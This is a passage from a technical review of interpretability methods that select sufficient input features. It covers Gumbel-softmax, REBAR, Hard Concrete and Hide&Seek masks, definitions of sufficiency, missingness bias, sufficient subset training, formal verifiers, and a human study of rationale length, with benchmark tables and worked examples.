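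For example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and random draws uᵢ of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the sums log pᵢ + Gᵢ are −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24, so the second feature is selected. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.20, 0.66 and 0.14. At 0.1, the value in the paper, the second weight is above 0.9999. All the randomness is in the draws uᵢ, which don't depend on the selector, so the gradient can pass through the formula to the probabilities. A high temperature gives smoother gradients, but the predictor trains on blends of features that it won't receive later.

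To select k features, L2X repeats the draw k times and gives each feature the largest of its k weights. This avoids summing over all possible subsets, which number about 24 billion when choosing five concepts from 312. The draws are independent, so they can pick the same feature more than once. If k is 2 and one feature has a probability of 0.9, both draws pick it 81% of the time, so the predictor usually trains on that feature alone. For the final explanation, L2X drops the noise and always lists the k features with the highest scores, so the second feature on the list may have played little part in training.

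### Actor–critic learning

INVASE, from Yoon and colleagues, does not fix k, the number of selected features, in advance. Its selector gives each feature a separate probability of being kept, and a random draw then keeps or drops each one entirely, so the predictor never receives partially masked features. INVASE trains the selector with an identity from reinforcement learning: the gradient of the expected loss equals the average, over sampled masks, of each mask's loss times the gradient of its log-probability.

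In the red-crest example with π = 0.5, the slope of the log-probability is 1/π = 2 if the mask keeps the crest and −1/(1 − π) = −2 if the mask hides it. The estimate from one sample is therefore either 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 or 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0. Their average is −0.2, the correct value, but each estimate is off by 0.8, and 0.6 has the wrong sign.

Subtracting the same number from both costs reduces this noise without changing the average. INVASE gets the number from a third network, the *baseline*, which classifies the full, unmasked input. If the baseline's loss is 0.25, the estimates become 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 and 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5. They still average −0.2, but each is now only 0.3 away from that average.

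All three networks train together. In each training step, the selector computes the probabilities and INVASE samples a mask from them. The predictor classifies the masked input, and the baseline classifies the full one. INVASE subtracts the baseline's loss from the predictor's loss, adds λ for each feature kept, and makes masks with a low result more probable. In reinforcement learning terms, the selector is the *actor*, which makes the choices, and the predictor is the *critic*, which evaluates them.

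The estimates remain noisy when there are many features. With 312 concepts, one number adjusts all 312 probabilities, including those of concepts that did not affect the prediction.

### REBAR gradients

REAL-X, the method of Jethani and colleagues, also uses hard choices and a penalty on the number of features, but it estimates the gradient with REBAR, a technique from 2017. REBAR combines the two ideas above by subtracting the predictor's loss on a softened copy of the sampled mask, made with Gumbel-type noise, instead of the loss on the full input. The softened mask resembles the hard one, so the two losses tend to rise and fall together and their difference is small.

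REBAR subtracts a number that depends on which mask was drawn. This would shift the average estimate, so REBAR adds the expected effect back. It can calculate that effect with little noise because the softened loss has an ordinary gradient. The final estimate is unbiased, like INVASE's, and less noisy, but each update runs the predictor on several versions of the mask. REAL-X also trains its predictor separately, on random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5, to prevent it from inferring the label from which features were selected.

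Yang and colleagues argue that both kinds of estimator remain noisy and need many sampled masks. In their 2021 tests, REAL-X did not converge on a regression task.

### Gates that can close completely

A Gumbel-softmax weight comes close to zero but never reaches it. Louizos and colleagues designed the *Hard Concrete* gate to reach exactly 0 and exactly 1 while keeping a gradient in between. To use it for per-example masks, a selector can output one number, log α, for each feature. The gate is then

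s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first line gives a soft choice with temperature β. The second stretches its range from (0, 1) to (γ, ζ), where γ is slightly below 0 and ζ slightly above 1. The third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

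Louizos and colleagues illustrate the gate with β = 0.5, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. If log α is 0, a draw of u = 0.2 gives s = 0.059, which stretches to −0.03, so the gate is exactly 0. A draw of 0.6 gives a gate of 0.73, and a draw of 0.9 gives exactly 1. Over many draws, the gate is 0 in 23%, 1 in another 23%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest.

The penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates. This has a closed form:

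Σⱼ sigmoid(log αⱼ − β log(−γ/ζ))

With the same settings, the probability that a gate is nonzero is 0.77 for a feature with log α = 0 and 0.14 for one with log α = −3. This probability is a smooth function of log α, so its gradient can be computed without sampling. The prediction loss gives no gradient for a draw in which the gate is exactly 0, but it does for draws that land between 0 and 1.

After training, the gate no longer includes noise and equals min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)). In the example, this closes every gate with log α below about −2.4. During training, such a gate still opened in up to 23% of draws, so the masks the predictor receives after training differ slightly from those it was trained on.

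Yang and colleagues gate each example's features in the same way, but with simpler noise. Their gate is max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ + ε)), where the selector computes μ, between −1 and 1, and ε is normally distributed noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a feature with the lowest possible μ still enters the mask in about 16% of draws, so a feature dropped early in training can return later. They also penalize giving similar examples different masks. On the five synthetic datasets where their method had F1 scores of at least 0.86, INVASE scored between 0.15 and 0.70 and L2X between 0.25 and 0.80. REAL-X scored between 0.71 and 0.85 on the four where it converged.

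### Mixing each feature with a random draw

The simplest mask has continuous entries that multiply the features, but a predictor that trains with it can undo a small multiplier with a large weight, as the previous section showed. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, found signs of a similar problem in COMET, a method that dims unimportant pixels instead of removing them. On photographs of ten kinds of object, COMET's accuracy was 88.4%. It was still 88.0% when they inverted the masks, so that the supposedly unimportant pixels stayed bright.

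Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep the mask continuous but replace whatever it removes with noise. The predictor receives

zⱼ = mⱼ·xⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)·x̂ⱼ

where x̂ⱼ is the value of the same feature in a randomly chosen training example. In practice, Hide&Seek shuffles every column of the training table at each pass through the data and takes the replacement values from the shuffled copy.

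When a mask entry is 0.9, the mixture has a correlation of 0.99 with the original feature. The correlation falls to 0.71 for an entry of 0.5 and to 0.11 for an entry of 0.1. Rescaling does not help the predictor here, because it enlarges the noise as much as the signal. Lowering a mask entry therefore removes information gradually, and the calculation has an ordinary gradient. Hide&Seek makes a hard selection only at the end, when it reports the features with mask entries above 0.5. Random replacement also makes it harder for the predictor to detect which features the mask has hidden.

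The loss for one example is

−Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c + (λ_t/d) Σⱼ mⱼ

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the predicted probability of class c. The second is an L1 penalty, divided by the number of features d. Its weight grows during training:

λ_t = (t/T)²·λ_max

where t is the current epoch, or pass through the training data, and T is the total number of epochs. Ellinson and colleagues used 500 epochs and a λ_max of 0.3 for their synthetic tests, which have 11 features. Fully keeping one feature adds 0.027 to the loss at the end of training but only 0.0003 at epoch 50.

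A strong penalty early in training shrinks all the mask entries because the predictor has not yet learned to use the features. Hiding a feature then barely raises the classification loss but always lowers the penalty. As the entries shrink, the predictor receives mostly noise and can't learn how to use the features, so the gradient that would raise the mask entries again stays close to zero. The problem is worse when features matter only in combination, since each looks useless until the predictor can use the others.

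Ellinson and colleagues tested other growth rates with the same final weight. When λ grew with the square root of t/T, which makes it large early on, Hide&Seek selected only 38% of the relevant features on average. Linear growth raised this to 78%, and quadratic growth to 98%. With steeper schedules, it selected slightly more, but the penalty had less time to remove irrelevant features. With the fifth power, 6.7% of the selected features were irrelevant, compared with 2.5% for quadratic growth.

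### Letting the number of inputs vary

INVASE and REAL-X already allow masks of different sizes, but the user can't set those sizes in advance. Vandenhirtz and Vogt control the size directly and let it depend on how difficult each image is.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt's masks select *superpixels*, which are groups of neighboring pixels with similar color and brightness, instead of single pixels. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the pixels in such a group often belong to the same object. To show the problem with single pixels, Vandenhirtz and Vogt hid 60% of the pixels in the photographs of ten kinds of object, using an evenly spaced pattern that ignored the content. A classifier trained on these images was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 89.4% for one that received whole images. A pixel mask can therefore be sparse and allow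 accurate predictions without showing anything about which part of the image matters.

The method first divides each image into about 100 superpixels with a standard algorithm. The selector computes values for every pixel and averages them within each superpixel to get the probability that the superpixel stays visible. It models these probabilities jointly, so it can learn to keep or hide related regions together. Gumbel-softmax sampling then produces a mask in which each region is either fully visible or black.

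The size limit τ is the largest share of pixels that the mask may keep. The size penalty is −log(1 − p̄) when the expected share p̄ is above τ, and zero otherwise. During training, each image gets a random limit between 5% and 100%. The selector receives this limit as an extra input, so it learns to produce a mask of any requested size.

For a new image, the method starts with a low limit on visible regions and raises it step by step until the predictor gives some class a probability of at least 99%, or 80% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Easy images can therefore end up with fewer visible regions than difficult ones. The rule checks only the predictor's confidence, because checking for agreement with an earlier prediction from the full image would let information from the hidden regions influence the answer.

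| Images | Average share of pixels kept | Accuracy with masks | Accuracy without masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 20% | 94.5% | 95.8% |
| COCO-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 40% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-9 (photographs, 9 broad classes) | 30% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 50% | 68.7% | 71.2% |

On COCO-10, 47% of the area the masks kept was on the labeled object, compared with 25% for random masks. On ImageNet-9, the figures were 69% and 39%. The rest of the kept area is not necessarily a mistake, since a background can help identify an object.

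When Vandenhirtz and Vogt gave every image the same limit on visible area, equal to the previous average, accuracy fell. With a stricter limit of 20%, accuracy fell further on the harder datasets, but a larger share of the visible area was on the object. The adaptive masks therefore include some regions that make the predictor more confident without showing the object. The selector also computes a new mask for each limit, so a larger mask doesn't have to contain a smaller one, unlike in *AnyBottle*, which adds concepts in a fixed order.

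### Six tasks with known answers

With real photographs nobody knows exactly which inputs a correct mask should keep. Researchers therefore also test selectors on synthetic data, where they know which features determine the label. Ellinson and colleagues compared eight methods on six such tasks, which go back to the papers on L2X and INVASE. Each example has 11 independent, normally distributed features, and its label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U). The tasks differ in U:

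- Syn1: U = X₁X₂
- Syn2: U = X₃² + X₄² + X₅² + X₆² − 4
- Syn3: U = −10 sin(0.2X₇) + |X₈| + X₉ + e^(−X₁₀) − 2.4
- Syn4: the rule of Syn1 if X₁₁ is negative, otherwise that of Syn2
- Syn5: the rule of Syn1 if X₁₁ is negative, otherwise that of Syn3
- Syn6: the rule of Syn2 if X₁₁ is negative, otherwise that of Syn3

In the first three tasks, the same features matter for every example. In the last three, the correct mask depends on the value of X₁₁ and always includes X₁₁.

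The *true positive rate* is the share of relevant features that a method selects. The *false discovery rate* is the share of selected features that are irrelevant. The table gives the median of each over 20 runs, in percent and in that order. The run times cover training on 10,000 examples and explaining another 10,000. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME have no selector. The random forest, an average of many decision trees, and the lasso choose one set of features for all examples.

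| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 | 5 s |
| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 | 1 h 19 min |
| REAL-X | 100 / 9 | 100 / 4 | 82 / 1 | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 1 min 16 s |
| L2X | 30 / 70 | 75 / 25 | 43 / 57 | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 | 3 s |
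| SHAP | 64 / 36 | 95 / 5 | 92 / 8 | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 | 2 s |
| LIME | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 | 10 min 54 s |
| Random forest | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 67 / 40 | 67 / 40 | 60 / 40 | – |
| Lasso | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 25 | 58 / 55 | 56 / 50 | 60 / 40 | – |

Hide&Seek has the best overall results. The lasso fails completely on Syn1 because X₁ and X₂ matter only through their product, so neither has any effect on average. The random forest is perfect on the first three tasks and poor on the rest, where no single set of features is right for every example. Nearly all the features that INVASE missed on Syn4 to Syn6 were X₁₁, whose sign the predictor can infer from the pattern of selection.

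The comparison is somewhat unfair to methods that need a fixed number of features. Ellinson and colleagues set this number to 5 for Syn4 to Syn6, but only three features matter in Syn4 and Syn5 when X₁₁ is negative. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have an average false discovery rate of 20% on these two datasets.

L2X's results also depend heavily on the set-up. With a million training examples instead of 10,000, it made no errors on Syn1 and Syn2 and found between 83% and 91% of the relevant features on Syn4 to Syn6. When Jethani and colleagues tested it on Syn4 to Syn6 in 2021 with 10,000 examples, it found about 80%, with a false discovery rate of about 20%. The much lower figures of 2026 therefore depend partly on the set-up.

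The run times depend on training length and network size as well as on how each method obtains its gradient. INVASE trained for 10,000 epochs and has about 100,000 parameters, while Hide&Seek trained for 500 epochs and has about 3,000. Noisy gradients are one reason INVASE took so long to train, but a smaller network would also have been faster.

Choosing λ is also difficult in practice, because on real data one can only tune it by how well the model predicts. In a version of the tasks with 89 additional irrelevant features, tuning this way gave INVASE a λ of 1.2 and an F1 score of 0 on Syn1. A λ of 0.6 gave a score of 100, but finding that value required knowing the right features. Hide&Seek scored 90 on Syn1. On Syn6, INVASE scored 84 even with the λ tuned by prediction, while Hide&Seek scored 70.

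### Correlated inputs

Real features are rarely independent. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the six tasks with the features of 30,000 credit card customers. The ten features that replace X₁ to X₁₀ include bills and payments from consecutive months, which are highly correlated. The customer's age replaces X₁₁. The labels still come from the six formulas, so the right features are known. The table again gives the true positive rate and the false discovery rate.

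| Task | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 22 |
| Syn2 | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 13 |
| Syn3 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 63 / 11 |
| Syn4 | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| Syn5 | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
| Syn6 | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

On Syn2, INVASE selected every relevant feature and no others, while Hide&Seek selected 67% of them, and about a quarter of its selections were wrong. Judging by the paper's feature order, the label depends on the bills from four consecutive months. Each bill is nearly the same as the one before, so replacing one month's bill with its neighbor's reduces accuracy only slightly. This could explain Hide&Seek's errors, but it doesn't explain why INVASE avoided them.

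Hide&Seek predicted the Syn2 labels better than INVASE, so choosing between the two by predictive performance would have favored the method with the worse masks. Hide&Seek's AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.885, against 0.863 for INVASE.

Hide&Seek found more of the relevant features than INVASE on Syn4 to Syn6, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 4% when the features were independent. With correlated inputs, a list of five features from any of the three methods would typically include one or two that had no role in the label.

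When the same models predicted whether the customers actually defaulted, Hide&Seek and INVASE performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.770 and 0.771. Nobody knows the right features for that task, so these scores can't show which masks were better. Outside knowledge sometimes gives a partial check. Ellinson and colleagues also trained the methods to distinguish four subtypes of breast cancer from the activity of 100 genes in 572 tumors. Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-X and SHAP all ranked ESR1 and CCNB2 as the top two genes, and earlier research had linked both to breast cancer. Each method ranked a different gene third.

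## When a selected set is sufficient, and when it is minimal

Anyone who can run the classifier can test whether a selected set of features is sufficient, even when nobody knows which features the mask should select. The result depends on what replaces the hidden features.

### Three kinds of sufficiency

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sufficiency. As before, the features in S keep their values, and the other features take theirs from z.

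- *Baseline sufficiency*: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for one fixed z, such as a black image.
- *Probabilistic sufficiency*: f(x_S; z) = f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ when z is random.
- *Robust sufficiency*: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z in a region around x. If the region contains all possible inputs, this is the strict definition given earlier.

Suppose a classifier predicts "cardinal" if a bird has a red crest, no blue wings and no webbed feet. Each concept scores 1 if present and 0 if absent, so a photograph of a cardinal scores 1, 0 and 0. Of the birds in the data, 10% have a red crest, 30% have blue wings and 5% have webbed feet. When the scores of the unselected concepts are replaced with random draws, the selected set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same at least 90% of the time.

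| What replaces the hidden concepts | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | crest |
| Always 1 | wings, feet |
| Independent random draws | crest, wings |
| Random draws from birds that share the kept concepts | crest |
| Every combination of 0 and 1 | crest, wings, feet |

When the replacement value is 0, the crest alone is sufficient, because the wings and feet already score 0 and replacing them changes nothing. The crest is left out of the set when the replacement value is 1, because it already scores 1. Replacing scores with a fixed baseline therefore can't show that a classifier relies on a concept whose score equals that baseline.

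With independent (marginal) draws, keeping only the crest preserves the prediction 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of the time. Keeping the wings as well raises this to 95%. The fourth row uses conditional draws. If only 2% of red-crested birds have blue wings and 1% have webbed feet, keeping only the crest preserves the prediction at least 97% of the time.

Conditional draws avoid birds that don't exist, but they mix facts about the data into an explanation of the model, as in the earlier example of body mass index. If a black face occurred only on cardinals, a set containing only the black face would pass the conditional test, even though this classifier never uses that feature.

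A common compromise is to use typical values as the baseline. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loan applicant who rents, has a high-school education and wants more than $10,000. The classifier rates this applicant a high risk. It rates the typical applicant, who has a mortgage and a bachelor's degree and wants $5,000 to $10,000, a low risk. Raising the typical applicant's loan amount is enough to make the rating high, so the loan amount alone is sufficient. Yet reducing the first applicant's loan amount makes the rating low only if the housing or the education changes too.

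For images, robust sufficiency usually lets each hidden pixel change by at most some amount ε. This can be a weak requirement, since the hidden part of the image remains visible when ε is, for example, 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If no change of that size can alter the prediction, even the empty set is sufficient. A very small robust set may therefore mean that the classifier resists small disturbances rather than that it relies on only a few pixels.

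### Unnatural inputs

A classifier trained on whole photographs may respond to the blanks when part of a photograph is hidden. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified the result as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". It was wrong whether they removed the most important regions, the least important ones or random ones. Over many photographs, its predictions shifted toward a few classes, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons.

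On such a network, the blanks can make a good set fail the sufficiency test. They could also make a poor set pass, for example if the original photograph shows a crossword puzzle. The color of the blanks also matters. When Jain's group ran LIME on the ResNet with eight replacement colors, the lists of top regions agreed hardly more than random lists would.

Jain and colleagues found two remedies. One is to use a vision transformer, which processes an image as a collection of patches, so the hidden patches can be left out. The transformer they tested usually made the same prediction when large parts of the image were missing. Retraining the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out also helped, but the masks then explain the retrained network rather than the original.

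The problem also occurs in transformers when patches of an image are blacked out. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant areas changes the label to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible.

Their remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its output. If z is the vector of class scores for a masked input, the corrected scores are Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the classifier's prediction on the full input. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima. Fitting a separate W and b for each fraction of hidden features worked better. On medical images, text and tables, the method reduced the bias and was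 often as good as retraining.

However, the correction depends only on the class scores, so it treats two masked scans that produce the same scores alike, even if the tumor is visible in only one of them.

Replacing unselected pixels with random values avoids a recognizable blank color, but random values can be just as unnatural. In one experiment with small photographs, Bassan and colleagues trained networks to select sufficient sets, and two of these networks kept about half the pixels. The prediction stayed the same 90% of the time when the remaining pixels were black, but only 16% of the time when they were uniform random values.

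### What a low L1 penalty leaves open

The L1 penalty is computed without the classifier's prediction, so a low penalty is not evidence that the selected set is sufficient or minimal.

We can extend the cardinal rule example, under the strict definition, with a fourth concept, "grey breast", which the classifier ignores. The mask keeps each concept whose entry is at least 0.5.

| Mask entries | L1 penalty | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
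|---|---|---|---|
| Crest 0.6, others 0 | 0.6 | no | no |
| All four concepts 0.6 | 2.4 | yes | no |
| Crest, wings and feet 1.0, breast 0 | 3.0 | yes | yes |

The best of these masks has the highest penalty. Training also includes a prediction loss, which favors sufficient sets, but only on average over the examples, and the penalty limits this effect.

When Bassan and colleagues reduced the weight of the sparsity penalty almost to zero on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the selected set settled at 50% of the pixels. They think the mask entries started at random on either side of the 0.5 cut-off and then barely moved. An arbitrary half of the pixels is probably enough to recognize a digit, so such a set can be sufficient without showing which pixels matter.

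### Deleting one feature at a time

A simple procedure can turn a sufficient set into a minimal one. It starts with all n features and removes each in turn, putting a feature back if the set is not sufficient without it. This takes n sufficiency checks.

Under robust sufficiency, the final set is always minimal. Adding a feature to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient, because fewer features are then free to vary. Suppose the procedure kept the crest because the set was insufficient without it. Later deletions only shrink the set, and any smaller set without the crest is also insufficient, so the crest still can't be dropped at the end. The same holds for every other feature that remains.

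The minimal set that the procedure finds depends on the order in which it tries to delete features. The earlier classifier predicts "cardinal" if a bird has a red crest, or both a red beak and a black face. If the procedure tries the crest first, it deletes the crest and keeps the beak and face. If it tries the beak and face before the crest, it deletes both and keeps only the crest. Trying the least important features first tends to give shorter lists, but this requires already knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

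With random draws, the guarantee fails. Suppose a classifier predicts "warbler" if a black face and orange legs are both present or both absent. Each feature occurs independently in 10% of birds, and the photograph shows both. The table shows the probability that the prediction stays the same for this photograph, and the average of that probability over all birds.

| Kept concepts | This photograph | Average over all birds |
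|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 70% |
| Face only | 10% | 82% |
| Face and legs | 100% | 100% |

If the requirement is 80%, the empty set is sufficient for this photograph. But the procedure starts with both concepts and can't delete either, because keeping only one lowers the probability to 10%. It therefore stops with two concepts, although neither is needed. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues note that, with random draws, finding even a minimal set for a single example is NP-hard for decision trees. The same task is easy for trees under the strict definition.

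They also proved that the average over all examples never falls when the set grows, as in the last column. One-at-a-time deletion therefore gives a minimal set for a whole task. If the random draws come from a fixed dataset, this deletion method is also efficient, even for neural networks.

Finding a smallest set for one example is harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves that, for ReLU networks, the problem is NP-complete with a fixed baseline. With robust sufficiency, it belongs to a class that most researchers believe is harder still. Checking a single set is already difficult, and searching over sets would be difficult even if each check were instant.

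Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a sufficient set within a factor of n^(1−c) of the smallest, for any c above zero, where n is the number of features. This holds whether the features outside the set are replaced with a fixed baseline or with random draws. For 10,000 features and c = 0.1, the factor is about 4,000. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks and examples may be much easier.

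### Training a network to select sufficient sets

*Sufficient subset training*, or SST, is the method that Bassan and colleagues propose in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* One network produces both the class scores and a mask with an entry between 0 and 1 for each feature. Features with entries of at least 0.5 form the set S. The network then runs a second time on an input that keeps S and replaces the rest. The training loss combines the three terms described earlier:

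L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss, and L_card is the L1 penalty on the mask. The faithfulness loss, L_faith, compares the network's second prediction with the class it predicted first, even if that class was wrong. Bassan's group set λ to 1 and tuned ξ.

The way hidden features are replaced during training determines which kind of sufficiency the network learns. They take fixed values for baseline sufficiency and random values for probabilistic sufficiency. For robust sufficiency, an *adversarial attack* searches for the small change to the hidden features that most alters the prediction, taking ten steps, each in a direction that increases the loss.

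The group compared SST with three methods that explain an ordinary network after training. Anchors and SIS search for sufficient sets by testing many altered inputs. The third, gradient search, is Fong and Vedaldi's method. The table shows the average share of pixels in the set, followed by the share of images for which the prediction stayed the same under an attack with ε = 0.12. The times are averages per ImageNet explanation.

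| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.4% / 99.3% | 13.0% / 90.4% | 0.5% / 80.9% | about 0.0001 s |
| Anchors | 9.0% / 97.5% | 20.9% / 86.5% | 20.3% / 88.9% | 119 s |
| SIS | 2.4% / 98.1% | 0.9% / 84.6% | 0.2% / 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4% / 97.6% | 60.7% / 92.4% | 79.0% / 90.9% | 267 s |

SST is by far the fastest, and on MNIST it also has the smallest and most faithful sets. On the other two datasets, gradient search is more faithful but keeps most of the image. About one in five of SST's ImageNet sets failed the test. The test favors SST because its network was trained against the same kind of attack, while the networks explained by the other methods were not. An attack can also miss harmful changes, so passing the test doesn't prove that none exist.

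Some of the computation moves to training. With the attack, training took about four times as long as usual on ImageNet and almost seven times as long on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points on ImageNet.

For text, SST needed much larger sets. On film reviews, it kept 29% of the words and preserved 98% of predictions when a mask token replaced the other words. SIS did almost as well with 23% of the words. When random words replaced the hidden ones, SST kept 50%. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, SST kept 39% of the words and preserved 96% of predictions with the mask token. SIS kept 13% of the words and preserved only 49% of predictions.

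Bassan and colleagues also tested whether sets trained for one kind of sufficiency meet the others. These are the results for MNIST:

| Replacement during training | Pixels kept | Survives attack | Survives random changes | Survives black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1.4% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 11.8% |
| Random changes | 0.7% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Black | 23.7% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.5% |

Sets of about 1% of the pixels preserve the prediction only while the hidden pixels stay close to their original values. Replacing the hidden pixels with black leaves the prediction unchanged only about 10% of the time, the chance rate for ten digits. A set's size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hidden pixels were replaced.

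### Proving that a set is sufficient

A *verifier* is a program that can prove that no input in a region changes a network's prediction. This gives a guarantee that attacks and random samples can't, but each proof can take a long time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, made such proofs practical for one type of network, which adds up a separate small network for each feature:

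f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_n(x_n)

The model predicts class 1 if the sum is at least zero. Since the features don't interact, each feature's term has its own largest possible drop as the feature's value changes within the region. A set is sufficient if the largest drops of all the hidden features together can't bring the sum below zero.

For example, suppose the sum is 1.0 and five features have largest drops of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. Hiding the first three can lower the sum by at most 0.9, so the other two features are sufficient. No smaller set is sufficient. If one-at-a-time deletion started with the feature whose drop is 0.9, it could hide nothing else and would keep four features, a minimal set that is twice the smallest size.

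The exact drops are hard to compute, so the method uses the verifier to narrow the range for each drop until the ranges no longer overlap and the order is certain. It then repeatedly halves the list to find how many features it must keep, which takes about five checks of the whole model for 23 features. The table compares its average set size and time per explanation with those of one-at-a-time deletion.

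| Dataset | Smallest set | Deletion in listed order | Deletion ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer (30 features) | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit (20 features) | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (23 features) | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

The new method found much smaller sets than deletion on Breast Cancer, but the deletion runs there probably didn't finish within the 600-second limit. On Credit, deleting features in a good order produced sets very close to the smallest size. On FICO HELOC, a dataset of credit applicants, the new method was slower than deletion. All the averages exclude trivial cases, such as examples where every feature was necessary.

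Bassan and colleagues also replaced each proof with a test of 1,000 evenly spaced values. This took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation and gave smaller sets, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on Credit and 25% on FICO HELOC. The rest had looked sufficient because the samples missed values that changed the prediction.

Even a proof of sufficiency holds only within the chosen region. When the researchers increased the allowed change in each normalized feature from 0.1 to 0.5, the average size of the smallest sufficient set grew from 1.8 to 3.8 features on Credit and from 2.8 to 5.6 on FICO HELOC.

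Ordinary networks are harder because features interact. In the rule with the crest, beak and face, any one of the three can be hidden safely, but hiding all three removes every reason to predict "cardinal". A verifier therefore can't test features separately and then hide all that pass. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by bounding the network's output with linear functions. These bounds limit how much each pixel can help a rival class, and the limits can be added up. If the total for a group of pixels can't change the prediction, the whole group can be hidden at once. *FAME* then tightens the bounds and repeats the process.

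The bounds overestimate how much changing pixels can affect the prediction, so FAME may keep pixels that the set does not need. An exact verifier can remove these afterward. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the combination kept an average of 114 of the 784 pixels in 34 seconds. VeriX+, an earlier method that uses the exact verifier throughout, kept 160 in 57 seconds. On one of the four networks tested, FAME's sets were larger than those of VeriX+. The proofs cover only small changes to the pixels outside the set, at most 0.05 per pixel for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, so they do not show what would happen if those pixels were removed.

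Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, though without the exact final step. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces computation in another way, by starting with a much smaller, simplified network and adding detail only where a proof requires it. A user who stops early still gets a set that is provably sufficient, though it may not be minimal. None of these methods yet scales to the largest current models.

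### Are the shortest explanations the easiest to understand?

Researchers usually prefer smaller sufficient sets because they expect people to understand them more easily. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this expectation with film reviews in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, where a *rationale* is the part of a text that a model selects to explain its prediction.

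The LimitedInk model selects a chosen percentage of the words in a text. It uses the same kind of sampling as L2X and, like the method of Lei and colleagues, favors continuous phrases. With half the words, its F1 score for classifying reviews was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that used the full text.

The researchers took 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly and extracted rationales containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words. For comparison, they selected random words of the same total length, again in continuous stretches. Participants saw only the selected words, with dots of random length in place of the rest, and guessed whether the review was positive or negative. No one saw the same review twice. In total, 110 people completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

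With 10% of the words, participants guessed correctly 61% of the time from the model's rationales and 63% of the time from random words. The model's longer rationales were more useful. At 40% of the words, the F1 score for negative reviews was 0.80 with the rationales and 0.70 with random words, and for positive reviews 0.81 and 0.71. Beyond that length, the improvement leveled off. Earlier studies of the same reviews had mostly used rationales of 10% to 30%.

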